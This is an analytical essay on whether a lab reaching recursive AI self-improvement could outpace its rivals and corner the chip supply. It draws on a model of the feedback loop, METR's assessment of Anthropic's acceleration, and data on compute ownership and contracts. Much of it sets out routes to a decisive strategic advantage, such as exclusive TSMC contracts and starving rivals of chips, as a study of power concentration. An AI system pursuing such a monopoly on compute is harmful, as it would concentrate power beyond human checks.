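Altman's staff had other reasons to expect a dig. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. Amodei was a vice-president of research at OpenAI until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues after disagreements about how to build AI safely. Xinzhiyuan recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it offered Amodei the job and discussed a merger with him, but he declined both. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India's prime minister asked the business leaders on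 stage to raise their hands together. Most joined hands, but Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, each raised a fist instead.

This history makes it easy to believe that employees heard a dig, but it is weaker evidence that Altman intended one. Anthropic was also publicly asking for something quite different from the third option. Long reports that the company had sent members of Congress a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department stop a lab from training or using a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill would apply to Anthropic too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose such rules, which they say would burden new developers too heavily. If they are right, the rules would protect the leading labs but would not give any one of them control of the chips.

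### Altman and Yudkowsky before 2026

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

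The part about DeepMind is well documented. Its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Altman co-founded OpenAI, so he was in a good position to know about the part concerning it.

Yudkowsky could hardly take the remark as a compliment, since he had long regarded the launch of OpenAI in 2015 as a disaster. He thought it destroyed an early spirit of cooperation among AI researchers and started a contest over who would own the technology. Altman's complaint about the third option is somewhat similar.

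Altman and Yudkowsky stayed on speaking terms, and later that month Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that there was some chance of AI killing everyone, and said that a post by Yudkowsky on why alignment is so hard was well reasoned and worth reading. He therefore probably knew in October 2026 that the GPU example was about preventing extinction, even if some of his staff did not. If the name is a dig because it implies a connection with Yudkowsky, then by Altman's own 2023 account it is also a dig at OpenAI.

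## Could fast AI self-improvement put one lab out of reach?

Altman's third option works only if the first company to achieve RSI gains a lead so large that rivals can neither catch up nor resist. This is possible, but the evidence doesn't show it is likely. The leading labs are close together now, so most of the lead would have to come from self-improvement. A head start of a few months could grow enormously or fade, depending on how quickly researchers run out of easy improvements, how much finding more depends on extra chips, and how easily rivals can copy the improvements.

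### A simple model of the feedback loop

Better AI software, such as algorithms and training methods, lets the same chips do more work. Once AI does the research, the same chips can also do more research, which produces still better software. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. Progress speeds up only if the AIs doing the research improve faster than their problems get harder.

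The simplest model of this makes two assumptions:

1. A = R<sup>r</sup>, where A is the amount of useful work that a fixed set of chips can do with the current software, and R is all the research done so far. The exponent r measures the returns to research. Each time R doubles, A doubles r times, so if r is 2, A quadruples.
2. AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so research runs at a speed proportional to A.

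To double A, the AI researchers must multiply R by 2<sup>1/r</sup>. Each doubling therefore needs 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before. But the research runs twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup> times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and if r is 0.5, it takes twice as long. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, calls the accelerating case, where r is above 1, a "software intelligence explosion" because it needs no extra chips.

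### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two labs have the same chips, methods and starting software, but one begins RSI three months before the other. Each lab's first doubling takes four months. The table shows the leader's software level divided by the follower's:

| Months since the leader began | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
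| 9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 7.9 |

At r = 1 the gap stays at about 1.7-fold indefinitely. At r = 2 it reaches about 7.9-fold by month 12 and 31-fold by month 13. The follower is exactly three months behind in every column, so the size of the gap depends on how much progress the leader makes in three months.

At r = 2, the doublings come so fast that the formula gives infinitely good software in month 14, which is impossible because software on a given set of chips must have some upper limit. If that limit were 100 times the starting level, the leader would reach it just after month 12, with a roughly 10-fold lead. The follower would reach the same limit three months later, erasing the lead. So even in an explosion, a leader may lose its advantage if it doesn't use it quickly, which is why the later steps of Altman's scenario matter.

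The model holds each lab's compute fixed and allows no copying, and both simplifications favour the leader in this example. If the follower had enough extra chips to do its research 50% faster, it would draw level at month 9 whatever the value of r, because six months at one and a half times the speed is equivalent to nine months. If it were 30% faster, it would draw level at month 13. A lab that starts first but has fewer chips than its rivals could therefore lose its lead before that lead became decisive.

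### How large is r?

No AI that does its own research exists yet, so nobody has measured r for one, and Forethought's researchers estimated it from history. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in March 2025 that r could well exceed 1, and Davidson and Tom Houlden published a more detailed model that August.

They started from Epoch AI's work on image recognition, where training efficiency had doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson raised this figure because it leaves out other kinds of improvement, such as models becoming more capable. He also lowered it because past researchers had more and more compute for their experiments, and AI researchers on a fixed set of chips would not. His central estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. He and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would squeeze more than three years of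 AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

Davidson's range for r covers almost every possible outcome of the race. At r = 0.4, the leader in the worked example would be only 1.2 times ahead after a year. At r = 1.2, it would be twice as far along as the follower, which is useful but hardly puts it out of reach. At r = 3.6, the formula goes to infinity shortly after month 10. A central estimate just above 1 is therefore stronger evidence for acceleration than for a decisive lead.

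The historical figures are also open to doubt. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of r use training efficiency, the compute needed to train a model to a given standard. Labs also improve inference efficiency, the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which determines how many AI researchers a set of chips can support. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for both kinds of efficiency.

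A second problem is that compute was also growing during the period the estimates cover, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains over older designs at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. If many improvements are like this, r would be lower for a lab whose compute had stopped growing.

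The assumption that AI does all the research is also too simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: each chip does more AI research, and fewer tasks remain that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so a million AI researchers may still have to wait for the human staff to finish their part. The model also allows for duplicated effort, so that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel produces less than twice as much progress.

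### Can research speed up without more chips?

AI systems that do research need compute both to think of ideas and to test them. If a lab has ten times as many good ideas but can run no more experiments than before, it will have to wait to test most of them.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Taxis and drivers have a σ near 0, because a firm with ten taxis gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift. If σ is above 1, enough research labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is between 0 and 1, the amount of compute limits how much extra labour can speed up research. If labour and compute count equally at the start, unlimited labour would make research at most 2 times faster at σ = 0.5, and at most 16 times faster at σ = 0.8.

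*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first estimate of σ for frontier AI research, using about ten years of data on how four leading labs divided their spending between researchers and research compute as wages and chip prices changed. The baseline model gave a σ of about 2.6, which would mean that compute would not hold back an intelligence explosion. But frontier experiments keep getting bigger, so the same number of chips can run fewer of them. When the model accounted for this, σ was about 0, which would mean that better AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.

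The two results come from the same companies but differ over whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test ideas at full scale, and the data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu also say they had limited data on research compute and wages. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists ways labs can get around a compute shortage: better extrapolation from small experiments, software that makes experiments need less compute, and approaches that need less compute or no experiments at all. AI researchers might be good at finding these, but that is hard to know in advance.

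If compute turns out to be the bottleneck, RSI alone would not put one lab out of reach. The lab with the most chips would have the advantage, and a leader would have to gain control of more chips before its lead became decisive. In Altman's version, this happens afterwards.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, up to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true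 figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

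When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The lower estimate therefore may not mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the rest of the industry.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers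 saw "signs of life".

Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models. Still, this was the best look outsiders have had inside a frontier lab, and METR was free to publish conclusions Anthropic disliked.

### How much faster are the researchers?

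Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, set out the arithmetic in a blog post the next day. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Training compute was growing no faster than before, so software had to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra put this at 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about how much AI contributed.
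2. Software progress depends on both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months of it, researchers need more help than they did at the start just to keep up the pace, so the figure today may be about 10.

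A tenfold gain in this sense is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra stressed that the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions in informal Slack polls to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them, and their average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and even an accurate answer would be little help in estimating how long they wait for experiments to run.

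An earlier calculation also suggests that AI's help is substantial. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used standard economic assumptions to work out what this would imply. If other research tasks hold coding back, coding must have become at least 23 times faster, and researchers will have spent much of the time saved on those other tasks. If coding sped up by less than that, the extra code must be more valuable. Either way, Kwa estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve.

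None of this shows what r is. When AI takes over work that people used to do, research speeds up even if r is below 1, because the labs have in effect gained many new staff. The pace could then level off or fall back. The assessment doesn't yet show whether the speed-up is a one-off gain of this kind or the start of an explosion. If r were 2 and AI did all the research, the pace of progress would double with every two doublings of software. A second doubling of the pace within the next year or so would therefore be much stronger evidence of an explosion than the first.

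*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that an AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

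Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the well-known 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now also expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but thinks people have changed their forecasts too much, and advises them to be ready for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal. That seems right, because the straight extrapolation that implies superintelligence within about a year assumes that the acceleration compounds, which is in doubt.

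### The threshold in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has told investors much the same story. Its safety policy defines a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and the company revised its share prospectus twice in two weeks as its view changed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the versions:

| Date | What the prospectus told investors |
|---|---|
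| 26 October | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
| 10 November | it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

The threshold is a doubling of Anthropic's pace, or as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling, so the company could declare the threshold met before any existing model had met it. The day before the last amendment, Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it.

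A model would also meet the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. This condition is nearer to what Altman's scenario needs, since a lab whose people still do essential research has not fully automated AI self-improvement.

A prospectus is an odd source for this kind of claim. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a risk, so its lawyers have reason to mention anything that might happen. Rapid progress also makes the shares look more valuable. But the claim doesn't depend on Anthropic's word alone. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated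 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The threshold is therefore a sign that Anthropic expects the loop to strengthen, but it does not show that competitors can no longer catch up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company as telling investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve RSI.

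### How far apart are the labs now?

The three leading companies' public models are very close in capability. In mid-November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, according to Mowshowitz. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scored 65, Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon 61. The three models came out within about two weeks of one another.

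Neither index converts directly into months, and a small gap in scores could hide a larger gap in the ability to do research. The benchmarks are also getting worse at telling strong models apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. But a large lead by one company in released models would probably show up somewhere, and it doesn't show up in these scores.

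The bigger uncertainty is about the models that companies keep to themselves. A lab can use a new model for research long before it sells access. METR recorded when models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, and the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration in Anthropic's progress look more likely than the public models do. Mowshowitz notes that from public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. METR did not make the same comparison for OpenAI or Google, so nobody outside the companies can say which has the best internal model or how many months ahead it is.

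OpenAI also describes its research as speeding up. If the leading labs are all accelerating by about the same amount, a one-month lead counts for more than it used to, but no lab has yet pulled far ahead. The current gap between them is probably no more than the three months in the worked example. Whether that gap matters depends on r and on whether the other labs can learn from the leader.

### How rivals catch up

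Knowledge in AI has tended to spread quickly, partly because knowing that something works is enough for competitors to reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, but hid the details of its method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of similar ability, along with an account of its training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. The last big acceleration therefore began at one company and reached its competitors within months.

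Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta recruited a group of OpenAI's researchers and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new superintelligence lab. Anthropic was founded by a group that left OpenAI. Researchers can't legally take trade secrets, such as code, to a new employer, but they can save it months of work by knowing which approaches failed.

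In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while he was working with Chinese firms. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would hurt the leading lab more, because a rival with enough chips could run the model immediately. The break-ins of 2026 give little reason to think AI companies can keep determined attackers out.

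A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the favourite target by November was OpenAI's Astra. Distillation is cheaper than original research, but the copy is usually weaker than the original, and the copier doesn't learn the research methods used to build the original.

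The labs evidently believe that their knowledge would help competitors. Anthropic described its redactions to the METR assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds.

In the worked example, a theft resets the follower's delay to the age of the software it stole. Suppose r is 2 and the follower steals the leader's month-old software in month 12. The gap drops from 7.9-fold to 2.6-fold. But the leader improves so fast that the gap is back above 6-fold a month later, and the follower has to steal again to narrow it.

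Fast self-improvement would weaken most of these channels. A company can't distil a model that its rival keeps for internal use, and a researcher who changes jobs may arrive with ideas already out of date. If AI does most of the research, few people may understand the latest methods well enough to take them to another lab. The labs' record of catching up in a few months comes from a period when progress was slower and the leaders sold access to their best work. That record is good evidence that a lead is hard to keep today, but weaker evidence about what would happen after RSI.

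Shared suppliers would continue to help rivals keep up for longer. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced AI chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design, so a better manufacturing process reaches several developers at about the same time. Anthropic trains its models on chips from Google, one of its main competitors. Better software would not by itself deprive rivals of these chips, and a follower with more of them could still make up for a late start. To stay permanently out of its rivals' reach, the leader would probably have to use its technical advantage to gain control of the chip supply.

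## Could a rich lab cut its rivals off from GPUs?

A lab that grew rich through RSI could probably buy most of the world's new AI chips, but that would not cut its rivals off. They would keep the chips they already use and could still add more, though more slowly. To take existing chips away, the lab would need the chips' owners to cooperate, its rivals to run out of money, or a government to step in.

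### Who has the chips now

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice an H100's peak speed counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock had tripled that year. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates of how much five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers:

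| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

No lab is close to a monopoly on AI compute. More than half of the world's supply goes to things other than the largest labs' work, such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose what people see on Instagram.

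Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly everything they use, so if either of them won the race to RSI, it would at first depend on compute owned by other companies, including Google.

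These figures are a year old, and the top labs' share is growing. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year while the world's has tripled. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing at those rates, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the industry would struggle to build chips fast enough. But it shows that compute could become much more concentrated without any lab trying to shut out the others.

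### Who has reserved the next ones

Anthropic's share prospectus is the most detailed public record of a lab's claims on future compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the company has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. It must pay $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total from the original filing, which probably covers fewer kinds of obligation.

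Much of Anthropic's compute spending is going to its competitors. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even for capacity it never uses. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute by 2029 from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. OpenAI has published less, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

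None of these deals appears to be exclusive. Google rents compute to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and SpaceX rents it to Anthropic and Google. The contracts also protect the labs that signed them, since a cloud company that has promised capacity to Anthropic can't simply rent it to a higher bidder. If a lab reached RSI in 2027, other companies would already have reserved much of the next few years' supply.

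### Where an exclusive contract would bite

If the leader wanted more than a large share of the new chips, it could pay a supplier not to sell to anyone else. AI chips pass through a few very narrow stages on their way to a data centre, and such a contract would have different effects at each:

| Stage | Main suppliers | Effect of an exclusive contract |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML | would stop rivals' suppliers from expanding, but only after years |
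| Manufacturing | TSMC | would stop most new AI chips outside China within months |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | similar, if at least two of the three agreed |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | would force rivals to change chips, which is slow and costly |
| Data centres and power | many landlords and utilities | would delay rivals in some places |

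TSMC is the most powerful of these points. It makes chips for nearly every designer, so a lab with exclusive use of its most advanced factories would cut off even rivals that design their own chips. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. In 2025 analysts at Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to take about 60% of the world's capacity for this packaging in 2026, so one buyer can already take most of the capacity at a critical stage of production. But Nvidia sells the finished chips to nearly every AI developer, while the leading lab in Altman's scenario would withhold them from its rivals.

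The narrow stages are also cheaper to buy than finished data centres. TSMC's entire revenue in 2025 was a little over $120 billion, while Epoch AI puts spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year. In principle, a very rich lab could pay TSMC more than all its other customers combined. But TSMC would probably refuse, because it would have to abandon Apple, Nvidia and the other customers it has spent decades winning, and then depend on a single buyer. The Taiwanese and American governments would also want a say.

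ASML would be a poor target for a lab trying to cut off its rivals. It is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it ships only a few dozen a year, and the ones already in factories would keep working. Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of the company in 2012 to pay for its research, but ASML still said the results would be available to every chipmaker.

Google would be hard to shut out because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, with help from Broadcom. Buying all of Nvidia's output would leave Google mostly unharmed, and it could keep supplying other labs. Anthropic, which already uses TPUs, announced in April 2026 that it would get several gigawatts of new TPU capacity starting in 2027. But Google still needs TSMC and the memory makers.

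An American lab would find it even harder to cut off Chinese rivals, because Huawei makes its Ascend chips with Chinese manufacturers and Beijing would not let the lab buy them up. IEEE ComSoc reports that Huawei's Eric Xu admitted a single Ascend can't match Nvidia's chips. Huawei makes up for this by linking very large numbers of Ascends, which uses a lot of power. Chinese developers are short of compute, partly because of American export controls, and a private contract could do little to worsen the shortage.

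### What happens if one lab buys most of the new chips?

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, of which the leader holds 20. Factories make 100 new units in the first year and 200 in the second, and the leader buys 70% of them:

| | Leader | All rivals | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| After one year | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| After two years | 230 | 170 | 400 |

The leader goes from a fifth of the world's compute to more than half. But its rivals' compute also more than doubles, from 80 units to 170, and they can train larger models than before. Even if the leader bought every new chip for two years, the rivals would still have their original 80 units.

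The result doesn't depend much on the starting point. A leader that started with 11 units, which is about OpenAI's share, would end with 221. If the world's stock tripled each year, as it did in 2025, a leader that started with 20 units would end with 580 of 900, and its rivals would have quadrupled their compute to 320.

Still, the leader would gain a lot. Suppose the rivals start as four labs with 20 units each. If they split the remaining chips equally, each has 42.5 units after two years, and the leader has 5.4 times as many. With that lead, it might stay ahead in research for good and have no need to cut anyone off. The rivals could narrow the gap by pooling their chips, which would give them 170 units to the leader's 230. They might well do so if they thought they would otherwise lose.

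Existing chips wear out or become uneconomic to run, so a leader that bought all new chips for long enough would eventually leave its rivals without chips worth running. If chips last about five years, the winning lab in Altman's scenario would have to buy the world's entire output for that long, or else use other methods.

### Could self-improvement pay for it?

Buying 70% of new AI compute at today's level of spending would cost about $700 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini. At that rate, it would take in about $46 billion a year and have about $24 billion left after paying for compute, before salaries and other expenses. The leader would need about 15 times that annual revenue and would have to spend all of it on chips.

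No lab is that rich now, but 15-fold growth is conceivable. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year in 2025, and at that rate 15-fold growth would take 14 months. A lab can also spend money it hasn't earned yet. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders arranged much of that debt before sales took off. They would presumably lend far more to a company that had achieved RSI, and less to the companies it was about to overtake.

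RSI would also let the leader pay more for each chip. Anthropic earned about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. If better software let the leader do twice as much paid work on the same chip, and the price of that work didn't fall, it would earn about four dollars for each of those dollars. It could then pay three times today's price for compute and still cover the cost, while a rival with the old software would lose money. This is the most plausible form of the economic power in Altman's scenario, because the leader could drive the others out without taking a loss.

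The price of AI labour would probably fall, though, if the leader flooded the market with it. Google and Meta can also pay for chips with their advertising profits, so they don't need their AI models to pay for themselves right away. But spending on AI already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, according to Epoch AI, so they have little room to raise it quickly.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores a more extreme version of the same idea, in which the country leading in AI could gain Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively towards anyone. Forethought calls the post speculative. A head start isn't enough, because a country that grows no faster than the others keeps the same share of the world economy however early it started. It has to grow faster than they do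 for a long time.

Anthropic's annualised revenue in mid-2026 was only about 0.04% of world output. If it doubled every year while the rest of the world economy grew by 3%, it would take nearly twelve years to match the rest of the world's output. It could take much less time with the very fast growth that some people expect from recursive self-improvement.

Altman's winner would not have to go that far. Spending on AI compute is about 1% of world output, so a lab could dominate the chip market while it was still a small part of the economy. RSI could therefore plausibly bring in enough money to buy most new chips, but it is less plausible that this would leave everyone else with none.

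### What happened when OpenAI reserved memory

OpenAI has already tried to reserve a very large share of the world's memory chips. In October 2025 Altman announced partnerships in Seoul with Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. AI chips can't work without HBM, which is made of stacked DRAM chips. OpenAI (2025) said the two companies were aiming to begin processing 900,000 DRAM wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month. Analysts put that at about 40% of world supply.

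The deal was less firm than the figure makes it sound. DIGITIMES reported at the time that Altman had signed a letter of intent. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* explains that the letters did not require OpenAI to buy any chips or the makers to deliver any. Burch's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (2026) adds that an adviser to South Korea's president tied the order to 2029, and that the 40% share is based on projections of future capacity. In February 2026 the two makers could together process about 1.3 million wafers a month, so the target was 69% of their total capacity at that time.

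Prices rose anyway, and by February 2026 DRAM cost more than seven times as much as it had the previous autumn. Stocks fell from nine and a half weeks of supply in July 2025 to three in early December, when Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand. SK Hynix expected the shortage to last until 2028.

OpenAI was only partly responsible for the price rise. Micron had raised its prices by 30% in September, before the announcement, and all the large cloud companies were planning to build more data centres. It is hard to say how much of the later rise the letters caused, but they probably encouraged other buyers to stock up, which raised prices further.

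The losers were mostly buyers of laptops, phones and games consoles. OpenAI's rivals paid more for memory but kept getting it. In May 2026 Epoch AI still expected the world's AI compute to roughly triple over the year, and thought Anthropic was probably growing even faster than OpenAI. When one AI company reserves a scarce input, the buyers who can't afford the new price drop out first, and the other frontier labs are among the last. OpenAI also had to buy in the market where it had helped raise prices.

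Burch offers a more suspicious explanation, that OpenAI might be cornering memory so that people can't run AI models on their own devices. Burch calculates that a 10-gigawatt data centre project would need less than 30% of a year's wafers at the full rate. But OpenAI had not committed to buy the wafers, and it has since forecast that it will have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. The theory is possible, but OpenAI's actions can be explained without it.

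### Taking away chips that rivals already use

Outbidding rivals for new chips wouldn't give the leader the chips they already have. To get those, it could try to buy the rival companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth well over $1 trillion each, and their shareholders might sell if they believed the race was lost. But the founders of Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta control most of the votes at their companies, so nobody can take over either company without its founders' consent.

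Buying out cloud contracts may be easier, and something similar has already happened. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI was using at the end of 2025. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year, or at most about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost up to $87 billion a year. A lab with enough revenue to buy most new chips could easily afford that.

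But xAI was willing to sell because it had more compute than it needed, and it was planning a much larger Colossus 2. A lab that believed the leader was trying to shut it down would have good reason to refuse to sell. If it refused, the leader would have to persuade the cloud company to break its contract with that lab, pay damages and lose the trust of its other customers.

Taking a rival's customers might work better than either. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's compute commitments are binding but its customers can leave at any time. It owes $70.7 billion in the year from September 2026, about one and a half times its annualised second-quarter revenue. It can pay only if it keeps growing or raises money, and its share sale was to bring in up to $64 billion. If a competitor with much better AI took most of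 its customers, Anthropic could become unable to pay for its chips and lose them.

Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a pessimistic forecast of demand, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still meet its obligations if growth is slower than expected. RSI at another lab would probably be a worse outcome than the one Anthropic plans for.

Even then, the leader would not automatically get the chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that the capacity Anthropic has leased is on other companies' balance sheets. If Anthropic failed, Google would get its TPUs back and might well give them to Google DeepMind. So unless the leader was Google, bankrupting labs that rent their chips would strengthen rivals that own them.

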